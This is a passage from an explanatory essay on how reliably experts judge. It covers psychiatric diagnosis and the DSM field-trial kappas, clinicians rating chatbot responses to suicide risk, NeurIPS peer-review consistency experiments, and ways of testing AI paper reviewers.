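A defender of outcomes can reply that no single measure has to be perfect. If several measures have different flaws, evaluators can use each to check the others. *IdeaTaste* does this in a small way, since the reviewers' ratings showed that a high matching score can go with poor proposals.

With three measures, the check can even be quantitative, by the same reasoning that identified Ruth as the most accurate of three raters. If the errors in two measures are independent, then

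correlation between the measures = first measure's correlation with merit × second measure's correlation with merit

Suppose that experimental results correlate with merit at 0.7, citations at 0.6 and journal rank at 0.5. Results and citations should then correlate at 0.42, results and journal rank at 0.35, and citations and journal rank at 0.30. An evaluator who knows only these last three numbers can calculate 0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30 = 0.49 and take the square root to get 0.7, the correlation between experimental results and merit. The same method gives the correlations with merit for citations and journal rank.

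Citations and journal rank probably share a bias toward famous authors, which could raise the correlation between them from, say, 0.30 to 0.60.

| Measure | True correlation with merit | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if citations and journal rank share a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental results | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Citations | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Journal rank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

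The best measure now looks like the worst, as happened to Ruth. Checking against several outcomes therefore helps only if their errors come from different sources. Citations, publication decisions and reviewers' ratings all partly reflect what a field currently values. An evaluator who already has two of these would usually learn more from running some of the experiments than from adding the third.

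## Can experts agree and still be wrong? Psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists can't check most diagnoses the way a researcher can sometimes check an idea, by running an experiment. No blood test or brain scan shows that a patient has schizophrenia, so the main way to check one psychiatrist's opinion has been to ask another. Psychiatrists have therefore worked for half a century to increase agreement between clinicians.

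### Why psychiatrists wanted agreement

Early studies found poor agreement between psychiatrists. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, pairs of psychiatrists separately examined 153 patients and chose the same specific diagnosis 54% of the time, a higher rate than in comparable studies. When both psychiatrists were certain, they agreed 81% of the time.

The US-UK Diagnostic Project then found that psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than those in London, who diagnosed more manic-depressive illness. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) recounts how the researchers used standardized interviews, ratings of videotapes and case records to trace the difference to the doctors' methods. London doctors would have diagnosed many of New York's schizophrenia patients with manic-depressive illness. Two New York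 psychiatrists could have agreed perfectly about such a patient because they shared a local habit. The comparison with London revealed that habit, but it couldn't show which city was right.

In the early 1970s Joseph Fleiss, Robert Spitzer, Jean Endicott and Jacob Cohen adapted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, to psychiatric diagnosis. Spitzer and Fleiss used it in 1974 to re-analyse earlier studies. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting kappas as 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for affective disorders, which include depression and mania. Spitzer and Fleiss counted only values above 0.7 as satisfactory, and concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good".

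A group around Eli Robins and Samuel Guze in St. Louis had already started on a remedy. The first edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), from 1952, had called disorders "reactions" to stress, which assumed a theory of their causes. The St. Louis group left causes out and wrote explicit criteria for each disorder. Spitzer built on their criteria and then led the work on the third edition, DSM-III (1980). In the current edition, DSM-5, the criteria for alcohol use disorder, for example, are a list of 11 symptoms. A patient with two or three of them has a mild disorder, four or five a moderate one, and six or more a severe one.

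Agreement in the DSM-III field trials looked much better. Boberg and colleagues cite an overall kappa of 0.72 from the manual itself, and 0.81 for schizophrenia. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (Spitzer, Endicott and Williams, 2012) cites an overall kappa of 0.66 from a 1979 article, for patients whom two clinicians interviewed separately. Boberg and colleagues say that psychiatrists then generally assumed the problem was largely fixed, and that few studies tested that assumption.

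### Two interviews with the same patient

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports how well clinicians at 11 academic centres agreed in conditions close to ordinary practice. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing the patient's earlier diagnoses. They asked whatever they would usually ask, then recorded on a computer checklist which criteria the patient met. The trials included patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms.

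| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa | 95% interval | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.66 | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.39, 0.50 |
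| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 | one site |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | −0.04, 0.19 |

These kappas are easier to interpret as predictions. If two clinicians diagnose a disorder equally often, then

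chance that the second clinician says yes after the first says yes = kappa + share of patients diagnosed × (1 − kappa)

At the Houston site, kappa for PTSD was 0.69 and clinicians diagnosed it in 42% of patients. If one clinician diagnosed PTSD, the other would do so about 82% of the time. If the first did not, the second would do so about 13% of the time. For depression, kappa was 0.25 and clinicians diagnosed it in 36% of patients. If one clinician diagnosed depression, the other would do so about 52% of the time, compared with 27% if the first did not.

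The same criteria also produced very different kappas at different sites. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. A new childhood diagnosis, disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, reached 0.49 at a site that mainly saw inpatients, but only 0.06 and 0.11 at sites that mainly saw outpatients. Kappa therefore depends on the patients and clinicians as well as the criteria.

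The result for depression was surprising because depression is such a common diagnosis. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, offers the explanation that the criteria cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. Another explanation is that depression often occurs with other disorders. Regier and colleagues imagine one clinician who finds that a patient meets the full criteria for depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, and a second who thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. The two clinicians agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three diagnoses.

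Helena Kraemer, a measurement specialist on the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News that when two clinicians give a patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. This view treats disagreement as error, which fits a case where one clinician forgot to ask about drinking. It fits the imagined pair less well, because both may have noticed the same symptoms and differ only on whether to count them once or four times.

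### Why the design of a study changes kappa

The DSM-IV trials, held before that edition appeared in 1994, used a very different design. Researchers chose particular groups of patients in specialist settings and used structured interviews, in which the clinician works through fixed questions. To measure reliability, they often had two clinicians watch the same videotape. Each of these choices tends to raise agreement.

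The intraclass correlation, which is like kappa but for scores, can show why. Suppose clinicians rate how ill patients are, and the variance between patients is 1. Chance differences between interviews in what the patient mentions and what the clinician asks add 0.5. Differences in how clinicians judge the same information add another 0.5.

| Design | Calculation | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
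| Both clinicians watch one interview | (1 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Each clinician holds a separate interview | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| Separate interviews with fixed questions, which cut the interview variance to 0.2 | 1 / 1.7 | 0.59 |
| Separate interviews, only clearly ill and clearly well patients, with variance 2 | 2 / 3 | 0.67 |

The clinicians' judgement is equally good in all four rows. In the first row, anything unusual about the interview affects both clinicians in the same way, so it appears in the statistic as a difference between patients. People who grade AI replies are in the same position because they all read the same text, so their disagreements can't be due to the chatbot telling them different things.

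William Narrow of the American Psychiatric Association told Psychiatric News that the DSM-5 trials had removed features that would artificially increase reliability. That makes a comparison with DSM-IV unfair to DSM-5. A comparison with DSM-III is fairer, because both sets of trials used ordinary clinics and ordinary interviews, and two-thirds of the DSM-III patients had separate interviews with two clinicians. In the figures that Boberg and colleagues collected, kappa for schizophrenia still fell from 0.81 in DSM-III to 0.46 in DSM-5, and kappa for anxiety fell from 0.72 to 0.20.

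Kraemer and colleagues disputed this comparison too, in a reply printed alongside the letter from Spitzer, Endicott and Williams. In the DSM-III trials, clinicians could choose which patients to evaluate. The organisers also trusted them to report every result and to keep the two evaluations independent. The samples were also small. Only three diagnoses or groups of diagnoses had 25 or more cases, and their kappas were 0.54, 0.59 and 0.65. Four kappas were a perfect 1.00, but each came from three or fewer cases.

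These are good reasons to distrust the highest DSM-III figures, but we can't tell how much of the fall came from the design, because nobody ran both designs on the same patients. The criteria for major depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording can't have caused the kappa of 0.28 that Regier and colleagues reported. It seems likely that clinicians in ordinary practice had been disagreeing about depression all along, and that earlier trials had made this hard to see.

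### How high kappa has to be

While the DSM-5 trials were still under way, their leaders argued that psychiatrists expected too much agreement. In January 2012 Kraemer and colleagues wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be almost miraculous and one between 0.6 and 0.8 a cause for celebration. They called 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. They based these standards on the rest of medicine, though few studies there have had two doctors examine the same patient separately. Kappas in three such studies were 0.36 to 0.60 for spotting anaemia by looking at the inner eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings in pelvic examinations.

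Spitzer, Endicott and Williams replied that psychiatric researchers had long followed a standard from Fleiss under which any kappa below 0.4 was poor. They pointed out that the researchers who studied skin infections had called their own result "poor", so it was not a suitable standard for medicine. They also argued that the DSM-III figure of 0.66 showed that clinicians in everyday practice could reach 0.6. Another critic objected in *A Response to "How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?"* (Psychiatric Times, 2012) that the DSM-5 leaders wanted people to settle for unreliability that had always been unacceptable. Kraemer's side answered that a standard should reflect how reliable useful diagnoses are, and that Fleiss had set his when there was little experience with kappa.

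The labels that researchers attach to kappa add to the confusion. One widely used set comes from *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* (Misiak, Samochowiec and colleagues, 2023) lists its bands as slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect.

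| DSM-5 result | Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974 | Landis and Koch, 1977 | DSM-5 trials, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD, 0.67 | Not satisfactory | Substantial | Very good |
| Schizophrenia, 0.46 | Not satisfactory | Moderate | Good |
| Major depression, 0.28 | Not satisfactory | Fair | Questionable |

Regier and colleagues replaced "acceptable" with "questionable" as the label for the range from 0.2 to 0.4. But they still used "good" for a range that Spitzer and Fleiss would have rejected.

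Kraemer was right that psychiatry shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine. But her examples are weaker than they look, because an unreliable first impression matters less when a better test can follow it. A doctor who suspects anaemia from an eyelid can order a blood test, while most psychiatric diagnoses have no such test. Spitzer's threshold of 0.7 was also a convention that he didn't derive from patient outcomes. Whether a kappa of 0.46 is enough depends on what clinicians do with the diagnosis and how much harm a wrong one causes, and the labels don't contain that information.

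### Agreement in recent studies

Studies since DSM-5 have not settled how reliable psychiatric diagnosis is. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) combined 93 studies in adults. Its pooled kappas are much higher than those of the DSM-5 trials: 0.70 for psychotic disorders, 0.65 for anxiety disorders and 0.60 for PTSD. But results varied widely between studies. For psychotic disorders, 97% of that variation was due to real differences between the studies rather than chance, by a standard measure, so the pooled figure doesn't describe a typical study well. PTSD had the lowest pooled kappa of all the disorders, though it was among the most reliable diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials, which tested it at two sites serving military veterans.

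Study design may explain some of these differences. Misiak and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 for schizophrenia in trials of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, compared with 0.46 for DSM-5. They think the gap is probably due to differences in method. But they also cite a meta-analysis in which neither interview type nor diagnostic manual explained why results varied.

Boberg and colleagues removed the interview by sending written cases to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor read up to two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as kappa, was 0.48. Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The analysis merged closely related diagnoses, which made agreement easier. Agreement was no better among doctors with 15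 or more years of experience than among those with less than five.

The average combines easy cases with hard ones. Between 88% and 94% of doctors chose the intended diagnosis for three cases written to show bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and depression. Depression was easy to recognise in a clear written example, though clinicians in the DSM-5 trials often disagreed about it in real patients. Most of the disagreement was over the study's four schizophrenia-spectrum cases. These make up nearly half the set, so the alpha of 0.48 reflects the choice of cases as much as the doctors' judgement.

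One of the schizophrenia cases divided the doctors between OCD (41%) and schizophrenia (37%). Taking the most common answer as correct would have made OCD the right diagnosis. But Boberg and colleagues had designed the case to meet the ICD-10 criteria for schizophrenia, and senior psychiatrists had confirmed that it did. The researchers suspect that doctors focused on the obsessive symptoms and gave too little weight to the psychotic ones, which take priority under ICD-10. By those rules, the largest group was wrong. Because the patient was fictional, the manual's rules were the only standard for a correct diagnosis.

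### Whether the category is real

Explicit criteria can settle whether a diagnosis follows the rules without showing that the rules identify a real disorder. Regier and colleagues use fever as an example. Doctors can agree almost perfectly on who has a fever, but fever is not a single disease, and patients with malaria need different treatment from patients with flu.

Under the criteria for alcohol use disorder, two clinicians who count symptoms carefully will agree that a patient with exactly two has a mild disorder. If the committee had set the threshold at three, the clinicians would agree just as well that the same patient had no disorder. Their agreement can't show which threshold is better, or whether a natural threshold exists.

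Robins and Guze had seen this problem before DSM-III. They wanted evidence from five sources:

- a clear description of the symptoms and of who develops them
- criteria that separate the disorder from others
- studies of whether it runs in families
- laboratory findings
- follow-up of how patients fare and respond to treatment

The last three can provide evidence that clinicians' agreement can't. If patients with a diagnosis have relatives with the same illness and get better on the same drug, the category probably reflects something in the patients. Reliability still comes first, because if clinicians can't agree on who has a disorder, a follow-up study will mix different patients together and find little.

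Schizophrenia has a mixed record on these tests. Misiak and colleagues report that 84% of patients kept the diagnosis over time in studies that followed them forward, and 67% in studies that looked back through records. They call this stability the most direct measure of validity, but a doctor who has read the earlier diagnosis may simply repeat it, which weakens the evidence. Schizophrenia also shares genetic risk with other disorders, and drugs for it also work in mood disorders, which counts against a sharp category. In one study of 762 patients with psychotic disorders, 45% fell somewhere between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Emil Kraepelin, who drew the line between these two illnesses in the 1890s, wrote in 1920 that the evidence did not support a strict separation.

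*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* describes the problem of telling schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder apart as largely resolved, because clinicians' agreement on all three, measured by kappa, was good. That is fair if the problem was that psychiatrists in New York and London used the same diagnostic terms differently. But good agreement doesn't show that these are three separate illnesses.

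Misiak and colleagues contrast schizophrenia with multiple sclerosis, which doctors diagnose partly from brain scans and spinal fluid. These tests aren't perfect; for example, the proteins that doctors look for in spinal fluid also appear in other diseases. But they provide evidence about the patient's body that doesn't depend on doctors having had the same training.

The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) went further with its Research Domain Criteria. This project looks for measures of symptoms and biology that correlate with genes and brain imaging, regardless of DSM category. The reasoning is that a category clinicians easily agree on may group people whose illnesses have different causes and separate people whose illnesses share a cause. A researcher who recruits only patients with a DSM diagnosis of schizophrenia would struggle to detect either mistake.

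The old categories are hard to escape, however. Misiak and colleagues describe a blood test that identified schizophrenia with 83% sensitivity and 83% specificity, meaning that it was positive for 83% of people with the diagnosis and negative for 83% of those without it. With no better standard available, such a test has to be scored against clinicians' diagnoses. If it detected a real illness that the clinicians' category only partly captured, every patient it classified correctly and they didn't would count as an error by the test. Scoring an AI judge against experts likewise counts it as wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with them.

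### Clinicians who grade chatbots

Clinicians now also grade how AI responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behavior. That figure depends on what counts as falling short. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues hardly agreed on such a standard, with an alpha of 0.15 across all eight of their criteria.

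Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and invented users, many of them at risk of suicide. Three licensed clinicians used a form with 30 specific items to rate each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. The clinicians' alpha was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82), and all three gave the same rating 75% of the time. An AI judge based on GPT-4o used the same form and reached an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating.

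The improvement resembles the one that followed DSM-III, and part of the reason is probably the same. Jafari's psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a chatbot has to remind users that it is an AI, which Expert C required and Expert A did not. On the form that Bentley and colleagues used, a chatbot that gives no such reminder is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm. Like HealthBench's rubrics, the form fixes the answer to the disputed question in advance, so a clinician with A's views and one with C's could give the same rating.

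The studies also differed in their choice of experts. Bentley's clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. They trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations, whereas Jafari and colleagues chose experts with different approaches. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that having a common employer may have inflated agreement. The overall alpha also pools five dimensions, so it may partly reflect agreement that some dimensions generally get worse ratings than others.

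Even with the form, some disagreements were extreme. When two clinicians differed, the most common split, at 27.5% of disagreements, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Disagreement on a single item can cause this, because one serious failure determines the rating for the whole dimension. Depending on the model, the AI judges identified 77% to 85% of the ratings where a majority of clinicians saw high potential for harm.

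Clinicians may also agree and be wrong about what helps someone at risk of suicide. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted real patients' suicide risk only marginally better than chance. Bentley and colleagues based their form partly on research and clinical guidelines, which is better support than clinicians' agreement alone. They say they don't yet know whether the scores predict how chatbots perform in real conversations or what happens to users afterwards. A follow-up study of the kind Robins and Guze wanted could test this, for example by checking whether people at risk are more likely to contact a crisis line after talking to a chatbot that scores well.

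## Is disagreement noise or a difference of standards? Peer review

Peer review is a good place to study whether experts disagree because their judgements are inconsistent, because some are stricter than others, or because they want different things from research. It is hard to find out why two psychiatrists give a patient different diagnoses, but peer reviewers leave more evidence. They each score several papers or grant applications, sometimes on separate criteria, and write down their reasons. On two occasions, one large conference also put some of its papers through the whole review process twice.

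### How little reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34 and the mean kappa 0.17, so one reviewer's score is a poor guide to another's. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, perhaps because small studies that find little agreement often go unpublished. Giving large studies more weight lowers the mean intraclass correlation to 0.23.

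In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported no agreement among 43 reviewers who scored 25 NIH applications, with an estimated intraclass correlation of 0 (95% interval 0 to 0.14). But all 25 applications had won funding, and the intraclass correlation falls when the things rated are all fairly good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) demonstrate this effect in *When zero may not be zero*, using 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. Across the full set, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept less than the best-rated 69% of applications, the estimate for one reviewer was exactly zero.

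Their demonstration probably exaggerates the effect. They picked the best applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which shrinks the differences between applications but leaves the disagreements about each one. Pier's applications had instead been through earlier panels with other reviewers. Assuming that quality follows a bell curve, that reviewers' errors stay the same size, and that those panels funded the top 18%, reliability would fall from 0.34 to about 0.21 if the panels had relied on the average of three reviewers, and to about 0.10 if they had picked the best without error. So selection explains much of Pier's result. The study is decent evidence for the claim in UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, but not for the conclusion other researchers have drawn from it, that peer review is completely arbitrary.

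### The same papers before two committees

In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Each committee had at least three reviewers per paper and an area chair, who oversees the reviews and helps decide. That year's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, revisit the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with a tenth of 9,122 submissions, without telling the committees, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

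| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Conflicting decisions if both accepted at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, if both accepted at random | 75% | 77.3% |
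| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The random figures assume that each committee accepts the same share of papers as the real ones did, but picks them at random. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average. Two random committees would then disagree on a given paper with probability 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, and each would reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted.

The real committees did clearly better than a lottery, but about half of the acceptances depended on which committee read the paper. In the same data, 23% of decisions conflicted. This figure is lower because it includes the many papers that both committees rejected. It also counts as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn by their authors after the first reviews, and without those the conflict rate is 26.6%. Some authors replied only to the committee that had scored them higher, which may also have distorted the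 result slightly.

The committees agreed much less on the best papers. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern for grants: pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable 81% to 82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Part of this comes from where the cut-off lies. Reviewers' scores were further apart on the poorer applications, but two low scores can differ a lot and still both fall below the cut-off.

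No conference seems to have repeated the experiment since. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, calls the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements, and uses public scores from ICLR, another machine learning conference, to estimate how often two committees would disagree there. Huang estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the papers, then simulates two committees for each paper. For 2017 to 2025, the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend. The true rate may be higher, because the main version of the method underestimated disagreement at NeurIPS 2021, giving 21.9% when the measured figure on the same basis was 26.6%.

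### Review scores and citations

Agreement between the committees wouldn't show that they had chosen well, so Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 review scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. (Citations are a flawed measure of merit, for reasons given in the earlier discussion of whether outcomes should replace opinion.) Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22.

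Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Selection could produce much of this difference even if scores were equally informative across their whole range. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, so their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with citations. If scores and citations both followed bell curves and correlated at 0.30 across all submissions, and the conference accepted the top-scoring quarter, the correlation would be about 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones.

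The real figure for rejected papers matches this example, but the figure for accepted papers is about two standard errors lower, so selection on scores alone may not be the whole explanation. Chairs also accept some papers with middling scores, presumably because they see other merits in them. If those merits attract citations, the correlation among accepted papers shrinks further. Pooling accepted and rejected papers doesn't fix the problem, because acceptance itself probably brings citations.

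Grant agencies face the same difficulty. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) found that funded applications have too narrow a range of scores for their later citations to be a good test of peer review.

Two other scores from 2014 correlated somewhat more strongly with the accepted papers' citations. The correlation was 0.16 for reviewers' yes-or-no judgement of whether a paper might have a major impact, and 0.25 for their confidence in their own review. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also get cited more. They think the overall score mixed several qualities, which reviewers may have weighted differently.

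### Noise, strictness and different weights

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that paper X deserves 8 for novelty and 4 for rigour, and that paper Y deserves the reverse. Ana's overall score is 70% novelty and 30% rigour, while Ben's is 30% novelty and 70% rigour. Ana therefore gives X 6.8 and Y 5.2, and Ben gives X 5.2 and Y 6.8. They are equally strict and neither has misread anything, so more careful reading wouldn't resolve their disagreement about which paper is better.

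Different study designs can distinguish this case from the others:

| Why two reviewers differ | The same reviewer scores the paper again | Their averages over many papers | Their scores on separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Score changes | Similar | Differ unpredictably |
| Strictness | Score stays the same | Differ | One is lower throughout |
| Different weights | Score stays the same | Similar | Similar, but the overall scores differ |

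Strictness is the easiest difference of standards to measure. Cortes and Lawrence analysed about 6,000 review scores from 2014 using the kind of model that underlies the intraclass correlation. The variance was 1.28 from differences between papers, 0.24 from reviewers' strictness and 1.27 from everything else, so strictness accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Correcting for it, as NeurIPS chairs have done since at least 2005, can't remove much disagreement.

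Differences of standards may matter more for grants. UW–Madison reports that each reviewer in Pier's study was consistent in turning the weaknesses they listed into a score, but that reviewers differed in how they did this. Some could have been stricter, or they could have thought different weaknesses serious, and a count of weaknesses can't show which.

After removing differences in reviewers' strictness, Cortes and Lawrence attribute half of the remaining variation in scores to "subjective" opinion. That label assumes too much, because this half includes everything particular to one reviewer and one paper, such as a misreading or a rushed review as well as a preference for novelty. No reviewer scored the same paper twice, so the data can't show how much of this variation would persist if they did.

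The model also seems to overstate how much committees have in common. If each committee averages three independent reviewers, the two averages should correlate at

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27 / 3) = 0.75

The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. (Cortes and Lawrence compare it with 0.50, but that is the model's prediction for two single reviewers.) One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee resemble or influence each other, which would inflate the model's estimate of how much their scores reflect a paper's quality. Evidence from grant panels suggests that influence can be strong. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, so reviewers had moved towards their own panel's view but the panels had not moved towards each other. At NeurIPS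 2021, the correlation between the committees' average scores also barely changed, from 0.575 at first to 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had talked.

Measuring a reviewer's inconsistency requires repeat ratings by the same reviewer, which are rare. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* had reviewers score the same application again after two weeks. They agreed only moderately with their own earlier scores and with the most common score, so some of the disagreement between them must be noise. Their scores may be less consistent than this result suggests, because they seemed to remember weaknesses from the first review.

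Much of the noise may come from reviewers noticing different flaws. Two reviewers who would give a flaw the same weight can still reach opposite verdicts if only one of them spots it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to split the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into claims. A paper's reviewers, usually seven or eight across both committees, raised 27 distinct issues on average, and 81% of the issues appeared in only one review. Only 34% of a reviewer's claims had a match in the other committee's reviews.

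Reviewers also made mistakes. A model checked their claims against the text for 101 of the papers, and the paper contradicted 18% of the concrete ones. This rate may be too high because the model read the final version. In 89% of all the contradicted claims, the reviewer said that something was missing, and the authors could have added it after the review.

Claims that both committees made were contradicted about as often as claims that only one made. Area chairs nevertheless relied on agreement when they explained their decisions. They repeated 6% of the issues that one reviewer had raised and 57% of those that three or more had raised. Whether an issue was correct made no visible difference to whether they repeated it. All 298 papers had been accepted, so the results might differ for reviews of weaker papers.

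The best evidence for different standards comes from co-authors, who could hardly have misread their own papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a parallel survey in which authors ranked their own NeurIPS 2021 submissions. Co-authors disagreed about which of two joint papers was better about a third of the time, compared with half the time if they had answered at random. They may each have favored the paper they had worked on more, but a shared standard should have produced more agreement.

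The organisers also asked chairs to explain the conflicting decisions, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the chair thought the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair sided with the other committee. Some chairs described differences over how much a contribution was worth. In other cases one committee had found a wrong proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. The replies cover both committees for only 18 papers, so they aren't a reliable measure of how common each cause was.

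In principle, an evaluator could measure how much weight each reviewer gives each criterion by asking for separate scores and seeing how the reviewer combines them. Cortes and Lawrence recommend separate scores so that the committee can agree on the weights instead of leaving them to each reviewer. But the simulated grant study suggests that reviewers don't judge the criteria independently. When the researchers made the approach or the investigator look weaker, reviewers also seemed to mark down the project's significance and innovation, although the descriptions of these hadn't changed. Separate scores for novelty and rigour may therefore partly reflect the same general impression.

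If disagreement came mainly from recognisable schools of thought, reviewers' backgrounds might predict it. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They found some, such as less disagreement between reviewers of the same gender, but most of the effects were small. This is only weak evidence against differing standards, because funders don't usually record what reviewers value.

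Across these studies, the evidence for noise is stronger than the evidence that reviewers weight criteria differently, partly because noise is easier to detect. None of the studies had the same reviewers score enough papers, twice and on separate criteria, to estimate what each reviewer values.

### How researchers have tested AI reviewers

The most common test of an AI reviewer is agreement with people. *ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b predicted whether ICLR 2025 had accepted or rejected a paper with 81.8% accuracy on 1,963 submissions, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The comparison favors the humans because their reviews helped determine the decisions they were scored against. A second committee would also have decided many of the papers differently, so a prediction scored as wrong may match the decision another committee would have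 made.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses a human baseline that avoids the first problem. It measures how often independent reviewers put two papers in the same order, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. But different people reviewed the two papers, so a strict reviewer on one and a lenient reviewer on the other can reverse the order. The baseline is therefore lower than the agreement between two people who had each read both papers, and easier for a model to match.

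Consistency is an even weaker test. *APRES* (2026) finds that committees of language models reach the same decision more often than the NeurIPS committees did. To compare a model with itself, the researchers ran it twice. Two runs of one model share its blind spots, so they are more like one reviewer reading a paper twice than like two independent committees.

Liu and colleagues want AI to make human reviewers more consistent. Their system learns from past reviews which issues people tend to raise and turns them into a checklist, which a model then applies to a new paper. In a study with 20 participants, the checklist cut the error in a ranking of papers from 0.48 to 0.22. The error was measured against the order from NeurIPS 2021, and Liu and colleagues say they aim for the average opinion of all suitable reviewers because true quality is unobservable. The result therefore shows that a checklist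 can make a paper's ranking depend less on which reviewers it happens to get, but not whether the average reviewer is right.

Counting the errors that an AI reviewer catches comes closer to ground truth. Liu and colleagues note that researchers often plant defects in papers and see how many the reviewer finds. The researchers know each defect is there, so the test doesn't depend on experts agreeing. But a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every planted defect, so the test also needs a count of false alarms. It is also a weak measure of judgement, because researchers usually plant errors they already consider important. The study in which 45 scientists graded criticisms of *Nature*-family papers is more informative here, because the scientists assessed whether each criticism was correct and then whether it mattered.

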